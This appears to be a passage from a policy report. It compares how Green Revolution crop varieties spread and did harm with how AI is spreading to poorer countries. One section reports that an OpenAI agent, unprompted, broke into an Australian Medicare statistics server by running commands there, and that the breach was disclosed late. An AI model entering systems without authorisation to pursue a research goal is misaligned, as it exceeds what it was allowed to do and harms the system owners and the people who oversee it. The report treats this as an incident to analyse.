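The fullest account of those decades is *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (2001), which CGIAR commissioned from Robert Evenson of Yale and Douglas Gollin, who later co-wrote the study of yields and incomes. It draws on separate studies of India, China and Brazil, and on detailed studies of 11 food crops that staff at eight of CGIAR's own centres helped to carry out. Evenson and Gollin counted more than 8,000 modern varieties released between 1965 and 1998 by over 400 breeding programmes.

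To estimate how much these varieties raised yields, the researchers needed to know how much land farmers had switched to them and how much more the new varieties produced than the traditional ones they replaced. They compared field trials, farm records and national statistics to work out the difference in production. Evenson, who later presented the results to the FAO, estimated that a complete switch would raise yields by 45 percent for wheat, 47 percent for rice and 50 percent for maize.

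The table gives breeding's contribution to yield growth in percentage points a year, not as a share of total growth, although the FAO labels the figures "shares" in its heading. A rough check confirms the unit. If modern varieties yield about 45 percent more and cover 27 percent of Africa's land, they have raised the average yield by about 12 percent. Over 38 years that is 0.3 percent a year, close to the 0.28 in the table.

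| Region | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 1960–98 | Land under modern varieties, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.45 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Latin America | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 52% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 0.69 | 58% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 27% |

Because small yearly differences add up, breeding raised yields over the whole period by about 40 percent in Asia but 11 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Sub-Saharan Africa's annual gain rose from almost nothing in the 1960s to half a percentage point in the 1990s, when it was still little more than half of Asia's. The Middle East and North Africa also started late, but by the 1990s their gains were the fastest of any region, so a slow start did not always keep a region behind.

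The international centres mattered most in the regions that started late. Varieties from the centres' own crosses covered 44 percent of the modern-variety land in sub-Saharan Africa and 51 percent in the Middle East and North Africa, compared with 30 percent in Asia, where national programmes were stronger. Without the centres, Africa would probably have waited even longer for modern varieties.

### Why Africa waited

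Breeders had been improving wheat and rice for decades before the centres opened, but nobody had done comparable work on cassava, which many Africans ate. Modern varieties covered none of Africa's cassava land in 1980 and 18 percent in 1998.

Evenson and Gollin think this history explains more of the delay than bad government does. They point out that African countries spent at least as much on farm research and advice, relative to the value of their harvests, as Asian countries did.

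Africa also lagged behind Asia within each crop, so the choice of crops cannot be the whole explanation. In 1998 modern varieties covered 70 percent of Asia's maize land and 17 percent of Africa's. For millet the figures were 78 and 14 percent.

Part of the reason is that in the 1960s and 1970s, national and international programmes released many Asian and Latin American varieties in Africa instead of starting the slow work of breeding from local plants. Except for wheat, farmers planted very little of this seed, which often could not cope with local pests or growing conditions. More suitable varieties arrived in the 1980s, and farmers began to adopt them.

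Similarly, farmers in Alabama had first planted hybrid maize about 20 years after farmers in Iowa, because the hybrids bred for Iowa were no use to them and breeders had to develop others. Alabama farmers had access to American roads, banks and universities, so the delay supports Evenson and Gollin's view that a lack of research can by itself hold farmers back.

Water was another obstacle. The first short rice varieties did best on irrigated land, and almost all farmers in West, Central and East Africa still rely on rain. Even in India, the first generation of modern rice would have suited only about 35 percent of the rice land. Later generations, with resistance to pests, diseases and other stresses, raised the share to more than 80 percent. Unlike India, many African countries had too few breeders to do this follow-up work.

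Low fertiliser use made modern varieties less attractive, but Evenson and Gollin argue that African farmers used little fertiliser because their traditional varieties responded poorly to it. Both can be true, in which case a farmer has little reason to adopt a modern variety or use more fertiliser without doing both.

WIPO's *Technology diffusion in agriculture*, a 2026 study from the UN's intellectual property agency, finds that Sub-Saharan Africa still lags well behind other regions in adopting improved varieties. It also cites an estimate that modern varieties raised the region's productivity by 47 percent between 1980 and 2010. That would be about 1.3 percent a year, more than twice the rate in the table for the 1990s. The 47 percent figure is also almost exactly what a farmer gains by switching completely to modern varieties, so it may describe only the land that farmers had switched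 and not the whole region.

WIPO's account of genetically modified crops shows that developing countries can adopt a new technology quickly under the right conditions. American companies developed the technology, but modified cotton spread faster in South Africa, soybeans in Argentina and maize in Brazil than the same crops did in the United States. WIPO credits quick approval in South Africa, and local pricing, supplies and institutional support in Argentina. Some Brazilian farmers brought the seed in themselves without waiting for approval.

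### Why some Kenyan farmers turned down hybrid maize

Farmers may also decide against a suitable variety they have access to. Hybrid maize and fertiliser raised yields and profits by 40 to 100 percent at Kenyan research stations, yet many farmers did not use them, and the share who did was not growing. Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, used surveys that followed Kenyan households from 1996 to 2004 to find out why.

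Ignorance was not the main reason some households did not plant hybrids. About 90 percent of the households had planted them at some time, and on average they had first done so 19 years earlier. At least 30 percent switched into or out of hybrids from one survey to the next, which suggests that hybrids were not clearly better for everyone.

Suri estimated that hybrids raised yields by 60 percent on average, after allowing for fertiliser and other inputs, but the gains varied widely between farms. Many farmers would have gained almost nothing, and they kept switching in and out of hybrids. A larger group gained a good deal and planted hybrids every year. A small group could have raised their yields by about 150 percent but never planted hybrids. They lived far from anyone who sold seed and fertiliser.

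For farmers far from a seed shop, the cost of getting the seed cancelled the benefit. Suppose hybrid maize would add $90 to a farmer's harvest, and the seed and fertiliser cost $50. The farmer gains $40 if the shop is in the village, but loses $10 if fetching the supplies costs another $50. Farmers have to buy new hybrid seed each season, so the travel cost recurs. Kenya also fixed one seed price for the whole country, which gave dealers little reason to serve remote villages.

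These estimates depend heavily on the method. A simple comparison of users and non-users suggests a gain of 50 to 100 percent, while following the same farmers over time suggests almost none. The gain of 150 percent is also a prediction, since those farmers did not plant the hybrids. But the broad finding is plausible, and it implies that a campaign to get every farmer to plant hybrids would waste money on those who gain nothing. A seed dealer in the right place could help some farmers enormously.

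Not every refusal is based on a sound calculation, however. Suri describes an experiment in western Kenya in which Duflo, Kremer and Robinson offered farmers fertiliser at harvest time instead of at planting. The offer increased fertiliser use about as much as halving the price would have. Some of these farmers evidently wanted fertiliser but had trouble saving for it.

### How one farmer's gain can become another's loss

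A new variety can affect farmers who never receive it by changing the price of their crop. For example, a market might have only two farmers, each of whom harvests 2 tonnes of rice, spends $300 growing it and sells it at $200 a tonne, for a profit of $100. One has irrigation and adopts a modern variety that yields 50 percent more at the same cost, while the other has dry land where the variety fails.

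Now 5 tonnes of rice are for sale instead of 4, so the price falls. The table shows what happens if buyers spend the same total on rice as before, if they are less willing to eat more rice, and if farmers can sell any amount on a world market at a fixed price.

| | Price per tonne | Adopter's income | Non-adopter's income | What buyers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new variety | $200 | $100 | $100 | $800 for 4 tonnes |
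| Buyers spend the same in total | $160 | $180 | $20 | $800 for 5 tonnes |
| Buyers want little extra rice | $128 | $84 | –$44 | $640 for 5 tonnes |
| World market fixes the price | $200 | $300 | $100 | $200 a tonne, as before |

In the second row, the adopter gains $80 and the non-adopter loses $80, although nothing on the non-adopter's farm has changed. Buyers get an extra tonne for the same money. In the third row, even the adopter is worse off, because the price has fallen by $72 a tonne and the cost of growing a tonne by only $50. Evenson and Gollin's summary of their research, *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, concludes that consumers generally benefited from cheaper food, but farmers benefited only where their costs fell by more than prices.

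The last row shows why trade can protect a small country's farmers from competition with one another. But trade also exposes them to competition from farmers abroad, since a large harvest in China lowers the price an Indonesian rice farmer receives. Evenson argues that this foreign competition had serious consequences for sub-Saharan Africa in the 1960s and 1970s, when its farmers had to compete with Asian farmers while receiving only about a tenth of the gains.

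Using a model of world food markets, Evenson and Gollin estimated that food-crop prices at the end of the twentieth century would have been 35 to 66 percent higher if developing countries had gained no new varieties after 1965. Another 6 to 8 percent of young children in those countries would have been malnourished. Without the international centres, but with national programmes partly making up for them, prices would have been 18 to 21 percent higher.

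These simulations depend on assumptions about how farmers and buyers respond to prices. They estimate prices, harvests and nutrition, but not the income that excluded farmers lost.

A poor family's loss would have depended on how much it sold. If the non-adopter in the example eats 1.5 tonnes and sells half a tonne, the fall in price from $200 to $160 a tonne costs the family $20 instead of $80. A family that has to buy half a tonne saves $20. Many of the poorest rural people buy some of their food, and bad roads partly shielded remote villages from world prices, so the losses in Africa were probably smaller than in the example. People who grew food to sell and could not easily do anything else lost the most. Families who owned dry land could not move it, whereas labourers could at least look for work where the new varieties had raised demand for labour.

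### Who uses AI

AI has reached poor countries faster than modern varieties reached Africa, but a similar divide has appeared. Microsoft (2026) estimates how many working-age people use generative AI, which produces text or images, in the richer "Global North" and the poorer "Global South". The last row of the table comes from its next report, published in May (Microsoft, 2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate relative to South's |
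|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 times |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 times |

Microsoft calls this a widening divide and says that use grew almost twice as fast in the North during 2025. That is true in percentage points, but relative to their starting levels, both groups grew by about 8 percent between the two halves of the year. The North grew slightly faster in relative terms only in early 2026. If use in the North grew at the same pace before 2025, it passed the South's early 2026 rate in about 2023, so the South is roughly three years behind. Africa's lag in modern crop varieties was much longer, since in 1998 it had not yet reached Asia's 1980 level.

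Some of the poorest countries fall below the average for the Global South. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found rates of AI use below 10 percent in some of the least developed states and a gap that grew sharply where income per head was under $20,000. The Taiwanese journalist 邱 (2026) reports in *AI也有貧富差距？* that Google also found a close relationship between a country's AI use per head and its income per head.

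Income alone does not explain how widely AI is used. The United States ranked only 21st in early 2026, with 31.3 percent of working-age people using AI, while the United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 percent. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, have lower rates than their income and internet access would predict. Better AI performance in Asian languages also helped use rise quickly in South Korea, Thailand and Japan.

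These percentages are rough. Microsoft bases them on its own usage data and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access, so they are less reliable where few people use its products. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also counts a person who asked one question the same as a programmer who uses AI all day. If people in rich countries use AI more intensively, the real divide is wider than the table shows.

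Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people, half the world, lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they would need to use AI. About 90 percent of AI computing power is in the United States and China, but a farmer elsewhere can use AI on a phone without a data centre nearby, as long as the phone has an internet connection.

The World Bank hopes to reach some of these people with "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular tasks that work by text message or voice call on a basic phone. Such a tool is less likely to favour the rich if people can buy it in small amounts. WIPO found that larger farms often adopt new technology first, and its figures for precision farming show one reason. A system for mapping the health of vines costs at least €16,500 whatever the size of the vineyard, which is €165 a hectare on 100 hectares but €3,300 on five. Seed is sold by the kilogram,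 so a poor farmer can try a little. AI advice by phone is more like seed, since a user can pay for one question at a time.

### Advice that helped stronger businesses

Getting AI to poor users does not guarantee that they gain from it. Nicholas Otis, Rembrand Koning and colleagues gave some small-business owners in Kenya an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to give business advice over WhatsApp. They then compared these owners' revenue and profits with those of owners who did not have the assistant.

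On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15 percent, while struggling owners did about 8 percent worse. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The more successful owners seem to have been better at choosing which suggestions to follow and carrying them out.

This is an early result. The assistant used a model from 2023, and splitting a trial into subgroups makes a chance finding more likely. Still, the explanation is believable, because a struggling shopkeeper has less money to spend on a bad idea and perhaps less experience in recognising one. A newer model might give better advice, but it would not necessarily have the information that the shopkeeper is about to run out of cash.

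AI has had the opposite effect in a more narrowly defined job. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, after their company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. Beginners and weaker agents improved most, while the best agents gained little.

The agents had a narrow task, training and supervisors, and the tool had learned partly from the conversations of the company's best staff. The Kenyan owners had to decide for themselves what their business needed. The trial in Nairobi's clinics falls somewhere between the two. Officers wrote better notes and treatment plans, but they often ignored the warnings, and their patients did not clearly recover better. A network that wants to help weaker users therefore has reason to start with well-defined tasks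 and to measure results separately for the people who began worst off, because an average could hide harm to them.

### Could AI lower the price of exported services?

Call centres and software firms in developing countries sell abroad, much as rice farmers do, so AI could lower the prices they receive even if they never use it. Suppose a call centre charges $1 for each problem it resolves and spends 90 cents on it. A competitor adopts a tool that lets agents resolve 15 percent more problems an hour, cutting its cost to 78 cents. If competition then lowers the price by the same proportion, to 87 cents, the competitor still earns about 9 cents on each problem, while the centre without the tool loses 3 cents.

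So far this matches the rice example, and cheaper or better tools for the second centre would solve the problem. But the call centres' clients can use AI themselves, whereas rice buyers in a city could not use IR8 to grow their own rice. If a bank in Ohio uses AI to answer its customers directly, it can stop paying either call centre, and the exporter would lose the business even if it had adopted the technology early.

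Software has more room to grow, because companies would commission many programs that are too expensive today. Whether this saves jobs depends on how much more they order. If AI lets each engineer deliver three times as much, engineers will have a third less work if clients order twice as much, and a third more if clients order four times as much. This assumes that clients still send the extra work to the same engineers, but they might have their own staff do it with AI.

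Rediff's *World Bank* (2026), a news summary, reports that the Bank found a large gap between rich and developing countries in both job automation and AI use. In poor countries, this gap may protect many workers who serve local customers. It may protect exporters less, because their customers are mostly in the countries where automation has gone furthest.

The losses would probably be concentrated in a few countries that sell a lot of office work abroad, such as India and the Philippines. Buyers of services would gain, including a hospital in Malawi that could then afford its own records system. Call-centre workers can change jobs more easily than farmers can leave dry land, but a country may struggle to find new jobs for many of them at once.

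Evenson noticed that the price effect leads countries to compete through publicly funded research. When farmers who were left out get a suitable variety, prices fall again and the first adopters lose part of their gain, so they ask their own government for more research. An AI network could cause the same rivalry if it helped its members' export industries, because a Kenyan call centre with a subsidised tool may win a contract that would otherwise have gone to a Ghanaian centre. The network would avoid most of this rivalry by working on services that people use in their own country, such as reading tutors for schools, because a better tutor in Kenya doesn't harm pupils in Ghana.

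## What harm the new crops did and how long correction took

The new varieties lowered the prices received by farmers who could not adopt them, and also harmed people living where the crops were grown. Insecticide poisoned farmers, wells ran low, and fertiliser seeped into drinking water. An international network can spread these side effects to dozens of countries along with the seed, so its value depends partly on how soon someone notices the damage and whether anyone can stop it.

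### How much of the damage came from the seed

Two NASA satellites recorded small changes in the Earth's gravity as water left the ground in north-west India. From these changes, Rodell, Velicogna and Famiglietti (2009), in *Satellite-based estimates of groundwater depletion in India*, calculated that Rajasthan, Punjab and Haryana lost about 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between August 2002 and October 2008. Rainfall was close to normal in those years, so they attributed the loss to pumping.

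Modern rice ripens fast enough for Punjab's farmers to grow it between two wheat crops, but it needs far more water than the maize and pulses it replaced. Government policy made heavy pumping profitable, because the government bought the rice at a guaranteed price and farmers paid little or nothing for electricity. In 2009 Punjab made farmers plant their rice later, closer to the monsoon. This saved water but left less time to clear the fields for wheat, so farmers burned more straw in late autumn, when smoke lingers over Delhi.

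Policy was even more to blame for pesticide poisoning. Malaysia had banned the insecticide monocrotophos for every use except injection into the trunks of oil palms. Dealers sold it in rice areas anyway, in bottles too small for the injection machines. More than 70 percent of rice farmers interviewed there could describe at least three of the ten main symptoms of poisoning from their own experience, according to Kenmore's *How Rice Farmers Clean Up the Environment, Conserve Biodiversity, Raise More Food* (1991).

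Farmers gained little from the insecticides. *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* (Thorburn, 2015) cites research in which more fertiliser clearly raised the yields of modern rice but more insecticide did not. *Management strategies for key insect pests of rice* (Heong and Sogawa) cites an argument that insecticides on rice did not pay once all the costs were counted.

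The loss of crop diversity, by contrast, came directly from breeders' choices. Nearly all the short rices carried the same dwarfing gene from Taiwan, and three-quarters of Indonesia's modern varieties descended maternally from one rice, called Cina. By the mid-1970s IRRI's own scientists worried that one pest or disease could damage them all. Genebanks preserve many older varieties, but storing their seed does not protect the crops farmers are growing.

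The new crops also changed diets. Farmers in Asia planted rice and wheat on land that had grown millets and pulses, which supply more protein, iron and other nutrients. In India pulses became more expensive, and people at every income level ate fewer of them. In the Philippines, intensive rice growing destroyed wild vegetables and fish that poor families used to gather from the paddies. People had more to eat overall, but many still lacked vitamins and minerals. Better varieties made grain more attractive to grow, and governments encouraged it further with subsidies and guaranteed prices, many of which outlasted the food shortages they were meant to end.

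### Infant deaths caused and prevented

Fertiliser in drinking water may have killed babies in India. *Seasonal effects of water quality* (Brainerd and Menon, 2014) compared the health of children whose mothers had been exposed to different amounts of fertiliser in water around the time of conception. Exposure varied because Indian states plant their main crops at different times of year, so fertiliser reaches rivers and wells in different months.

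Riley (2012) summarises an early version of the results in *Unit 4 Macro*. Infant deaths were about 4.6 percent higher when the level of fertiliser chemicals in the month of conception was 10 percent higher. The published paper found the worst effects among the children of poor, uneducated women. Part of the result may be due to other things that change with the planting season, such as how hard pregnant women work in the fields.

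Modern seed needs more fertiliser than traditional seed, so the new varieties are partly responsible for the harm. But the slides for *Seasonal Effects of Water Quality on Infant and Child Health in India*, the early version of the paper (Brainerd and Menon, 2012), also describe nitrogen fertiliser as heavily over-used. India subsidised the fertiliser, which gave farmers less reason to use it carefully.

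The lives saved by the new crops far outnumber these deaths. Jan von der Goltz and colleagues studied more than 600,000 children in 37 developing countries, comparing places and years in which farmers grew more or less of the modern varieties. They estimate that the varieties lowered infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from 18 percent, with larger declines among poor households. By 2000 that meant 3 to 6 million fewer infant deaths a year, according to UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*.

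Both findings can be expressed as deaths per 1,000 births. India's infant mortality fell from 163.8 per 1,000 births in 1960 to 66.6 in 2000 (Fenske, Mirza and Kala 2018). At the 2000 rate, 4.6 percent more deaths for each 10 percent rise in fertiliser chemicals is about 3 more deaths per 1,000 births. The new varieties prevented an estimated 24 to 53 deaths per 1,000 births across the countries studied. Fertiliser levels rose by far more than 10 percent over those decades, so the harm may have been large. But modern seed and fertiliser usually arrived in the same places, so the estimate of lives saved should already account for most of the harm fertiliser did to babies.

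That estimate could be too high if places that received the seed early also got clinics and roads early. It also leaves out slower damage, such as the water shortages that later generations in Punjab will face. Even so, the varieties very probably saved many more infants than they harmed. But much of the harm was unnecessary, and rice farming in Indonesia shows why it lasted so long.

### How insecticide created a pest

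The brown planthopper is an insect about three millimetres long that sucks sap from rice. It has always lived in Asia's rice fields, but it did so little damage that two standard 1960s books on Asian rice pests did not include a picture of it.

Predators kept the planthopper in check. Early in the season, a flooded field fills with tiny insects that feed on plankton and rotting plants. Spiders and water bugs eat these and multiply before the planthoppers become numerous. One species of bug then sucks out the planthoppers' eggs, water striders take the newly hatched young, and spiders catch the older ones.

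A farmer who sprays against leaf-eating insects also kills the predators that eat planthoppers. Many planthopper eggs survive because the female lays them inside the rice plant, where the spray does not reach. She lays 200 to 400 eggs, and a generation takes only about 22 days.

Peter Kenmore, who studied planthoppers in the Philippines and later led FAO's rice pest programme, found that spraying raised their survival more than tenfold. If ten times as many survive in each generation, there are 100 times as many after two generations and 1,000 times after three. Kenmore reports densities hundreds of times higher within a single crop. At those densities the plants turn brown and die, which farmers call hopperburn.

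Modern rice did help planthoppers, which thrive in dense, well-fertilised fields. A 1991 experiment on farms in Vietnam's Mekong Delta separated the effects of fertiliser and insecticide. In a field with extra fertiliser and no insecticide, planthoppers laid many eggs but predators ate them. A field with insecticide and the usual amount of fertiliser had a serious outbreak and yielded less.

### Twenty-two years from damage to ban

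IRRI saw the first patches of hopperburn on its own farm in 1964, two years after it began field experiments with modern rice. The first sign that insecticide was responsible came from surveys in West Java in 1970 and 1971, which found ten times as many planthoppers in sprayed fields as in unsprayed ones.

By then Indonesia's government was promoting insecticide across the country. Farmers who bought seed on credit also had to take fertiliser and pesticide, and to spray on a fixed schedule whether or not they saw pests. The Indonesian word for pesticide, *obat*, also means medicine. In some areas officials cut down the crops of farmers who had not planted the latest varieties. By 1984 about 14,000 government farm advisers were taking the official instructions to village groups every two weeks.

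In 1977 planthoppers destroyed over a million tonnes of Indonesian rice, enough to feed 2.5 million people for a year. IRRI had bred a variety, IR26, that the insects disliked, but the insects adapted to it within three seasons. In 1978 scientists advising IRRI and the World Bank still concluded that Indonesia's main need in pest control was more insecticide. Losses in 1979 were the second worst on record.

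Kenmore finished his field research in 1980 and published it with colleagues in 1984. But another resistant variety, IR36, had brought the pest under control in the meantime, so the government had little reason to listen. Indonesia became self-sufficient in rice in 1984, and FAO gave President Suharto a gold medal. Then the insects adapted again, and in 1985 and 1986 they destroyed about 275,000 hectares of rice.

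Reports of crop damage embarrassed whoever was in charge, so each level of the agriculture ministry passed on a smaller figure than it had received, and Suharto did not learn of the losses from his officials. Eventually farmers from his home village complained to his brother, and the national planning agency investigated. In October 1986 scientists from FAO and an Indonesian university brought matchboxes of live insects and spiders into the president's office to show him how the predators worked.

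The following month Suharto banned 57 insecticide products from use on rice and made it national policy to control pests mainly through their natural enemies. His government then phased out an 85 percent subsidy on insecticides over two years. He probably acted partly to save money. The subsidy cost more than $100 million a year, and according to a summary published by CBD, the UN's biodiversity convention, the fall in oil prices in 1986 had strained Indonesia's budget.

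The ban came 22 years after the first damage at IRRI, about 15 years after the surveys in West Java and six years after Kenmore's research. The agriculture ministry had close ties to pesticide companies, and the government had protected local manufacturers from foreign competition since 1976. Many of the extension workers who advised farmers also distributed pesticides.

### What the ban and the training achieved

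By 1990 Indonesia was producing over 12 percent more rice than before the ban and less than half as much pesticide. Farmers cut back from more than four sprays a season to fewer than two and a half, and planthopper damage fell steadily.

Kenmore compares Indonesia with Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, which had no such policy. He overstates the strength of this comparison when he calls it perhaps the best controlled experiment on earth in farm policy. Suharto's order also required farmers in affected areas to plant resistant rice, which would have reduced the damage for a while even without the ban. Kenmore was also judging a policy he had helped to bring about. Still, if insecticide had been protecting the harvest, halving its use should have reduced yields, and there is no sign that it did.

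The first attempt to train farmers failed. The extension service spent the whole budget of about $4 million in seven months and reached less than a tenth of the 10,300 farmers it had planned to train. Fewer than a quarter of the farmers it reached entered a rice field during the course.

In 1989 the United States paid for a new programme, which was put under the planning agency because its backers wanted to keep it away from the agriculture ministry. At each "farmer field school", about 25 farmers met every week for a season. They tended one plot according to the ministry's spraying guidelines and decided how to treat another from what they saw in it. They put netting over rice plants and watched which insects ate which. Farmers who took part cut their spraying from about 2.2 applications a season to 0.8, according to Kenmore, and their yields and profits rose. By 1999 over a million farmers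 had attended.

*Sending Farmers Back to School* (Feder, Murgai and Quizon, 2004), a more careful study, followed Indonesian farmers from 1991 to 1999 and found no significant effect on yields or pesticide use among those who had attended or their neighbours. Part of the difference in results may be due to the programme's rapid growth, which Thorburn says lowered its quality. The ban and the end of the subsidy probably mattered more than the schools, because they affected every rice farmer at once.

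In 1990 another insect, the white stemborer, attacked rice in West Java. Some officials wanted the banned chemicals back, and the journalist Pisani reported that ministers were reconsidering the ban. They kept it, and villagers and schoolchildren collected the insects' eggs from the fields by hand. The districts with the worst damage had used the most of one insecticide that was still legal. Farmers there had also planted IR64, which the government recommended because it resisted planthoppers, but stemborers damaged it more than the older variety Cisadane.

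The correction did not last. Suharto resigned in 1998, the national training programme ended in 1999, and the agriculture ministry relaxed its controls on pesticides to make them cheaper. The minister later argued that this was safe because Indonesian farmers had learned to use pesticides properly, but only about 2 percent of rice farmers and farm workers had attended a field school. Between 2000 and 2012 the value of pesticide imports rose sixfold. Pesticide companies hired their own field workers and offered farmers free shirts and the chance to win a pilgrimage to Mecca.

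Planthoppers returned in large numbers from 2009, and losses in the main rice areas were close to those of 1985–86 or greater. Some farmers were spraying up to nine times a season, according to Asian Scientist's *Fast-Breeding Insect Devastates Java's Rice* (2014), while Vietnam had banned many pesticides and was encouraging the planthopper's predators.

### Who noticed and who could act

The people who noticed each kind of damage were rarely the ones who could stop it.

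| Harm | Who noticed | Who could act | Who had reasons to resist | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planthopper outbreaks | Field surveyors, then IRRI and FAO scientists | Indonesia's president and planning agency | The agriculture ministry and pesticide makers | About 15 years from the first surveys to the ban |
| Pesticide poisoning | Farmers themselves | National regulators | Makers and dealers | Malaysian farmers still used monocrotophos on rice in 1990 despite a ban |
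| Falling groundwater | Farmers with wells, then hydrologists | State and national governments | Farmers who depended on cheap power and guaranteed prices | Punjab limited early planting in 2009, over 40 years after the new seed arrived |
| Fertiliser in water | Economists who matched water tests to health surveys | The national government, through its subsidies | Farmers and fertiliser makers | The study appeared over 45 years after the new seed, and India still subsidises fertiliser |
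| Poorer diets | Nutrition researchers | Governments that supported grain prices | Grain farmers | Experts widely recognised the problem by the early 1990s, but many of the policies remain |

IRRI could breed resistant rice but had no power to end a subsidy or ban a chemical. Although its scientists helped find the cause of the outbreaks, its new varieties also let the government delay dealing with that cause. Farmers often knew about the harm first but had the least influence. In every case someone also made money from the harmful practice, so evidence alone seldom changed it quickly.

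### Wrong advice and lost skills

AI can also cause harm that nobody intends. For example, an assistant could give the same wrong advice everywhere, much as Indonesia's extension workers did.

The health ministry in the earlier example would receive 50 million answers a year from its AI assistant. Suppose one answer in 100,000 recommends a dangerous dose. That makes 500 dangerous answers a year. With 10,000 health workers, the average worker would see one only every 20 years and would probably take it for a stray mistake. If the ministry checked 1,000 random answers, it would have about a 1 percent chance of finding one, so it would have to test the riskiest questions deliberately.

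Even a government with many experts can miss AI's errors. In August 2025, academics noticed that an A$439,000 report by the consulting firm Deloitte for Australia's employment department cited works that did not exist and misstated a court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI and gave a partial refund, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The academics spotted the fakes because they knew the literature well, and few people could have done the same for a report on a subject like farm policy in Chad.

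A loss of skill is harder to see, because performance may look fine while the AI is working. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, the figure for patients examined without AI was 22.4 percent. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between them may explain part of the drop.

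A randomised experiment in a Turkish school supports the same conclusion. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. They did much better during practice, but in an exam without it they scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had never had it. The researchers found this loss only because they tested pupils with the AI switched off, and a ministry that looked only at homework would have judged the chatbot a success. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss, so the harm depended heavily on the tool's design.

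Healthdirect's *An AI health assistant Australians can trust* describes another safeguard, letting users of a public assistant switch to a nurse at any point. This helps only users who doubt an answer, and it requires spare nurses, whom many poor countries do not have.

### How OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government system

A non-frontier state can also suffer an AI accident without having adopted AI. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was running an AI agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent, which was researching medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

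Nobody had asked the agent to break in, but it found a way to make the site's server run its commands without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages released in the Australian parliament.

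| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that takes security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
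| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, then waited about four weeks before emailing Services Australia, which had not known about it. The Australian government took another nine days to tell its own AI experts. Indonesian farmers could at least see that their rice was dying, whereas only OpenAI, whose system had caused the harm, knew about the breach until it sent the email.

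Three months is far less than the 15 years Indonesia needed, but the two cases are hard to compare. The breach was a single event that left records on a company's computers, and engineers could fix the weakness once they knew about it. A slow decline in doctors' skills leaves no such record. The breach also did little damage. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

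OpenAI told an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had built its procedures for malicious attacks, so officials were slow to see why an accident by an AI agent mattered.

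### Testing and reporting outside the frontier states

In November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. Australia's AI Safety Institute would test the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government hopes to pass the law in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where people with the skills for this work would come from.

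Most non-frontier states have less. When governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, Kenya was the only African founding member, and Latin America had none. Local researchers can still run valuable tests, as the clinic trial in Nairobi showed, but a trial of one tool takes months and costs money.

Reporting rules mostly protect the places that wrote them. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, so even its smallest members benefit from the size of its market. A California law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to a state office. Anyone can send a case to the AI Incident Database, but the database depends heavily on news coverage, so it will tend to miss harm where few journalists write about AI.

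Most governments would therefore have to rely on a foreign company to tell them what its systems had done. The Australian review recommended encouraging AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, partly to gain more leverage over them. Australia is a rich country with a large market for AI. Malawi would find it much harder to attract those companies or make them answer its questions.

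## Which features of crop research an AI network could copy

Several small countries acting together might get better answers from an AI company than Malawi could alone. But a shared network would also have to produce something people use, as the crop centres did. Five features of crop research helped the centres do this, and AI shares most of them only partly.

| Feature | In crop research | In AI |
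|---|---|---|
| Users can reproduce and keep the output | Yes for most staple crops, though farmers buy hybrid seed every season | Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but running it takes chips and electricity; hosted access lasts only as long as the provider allows |
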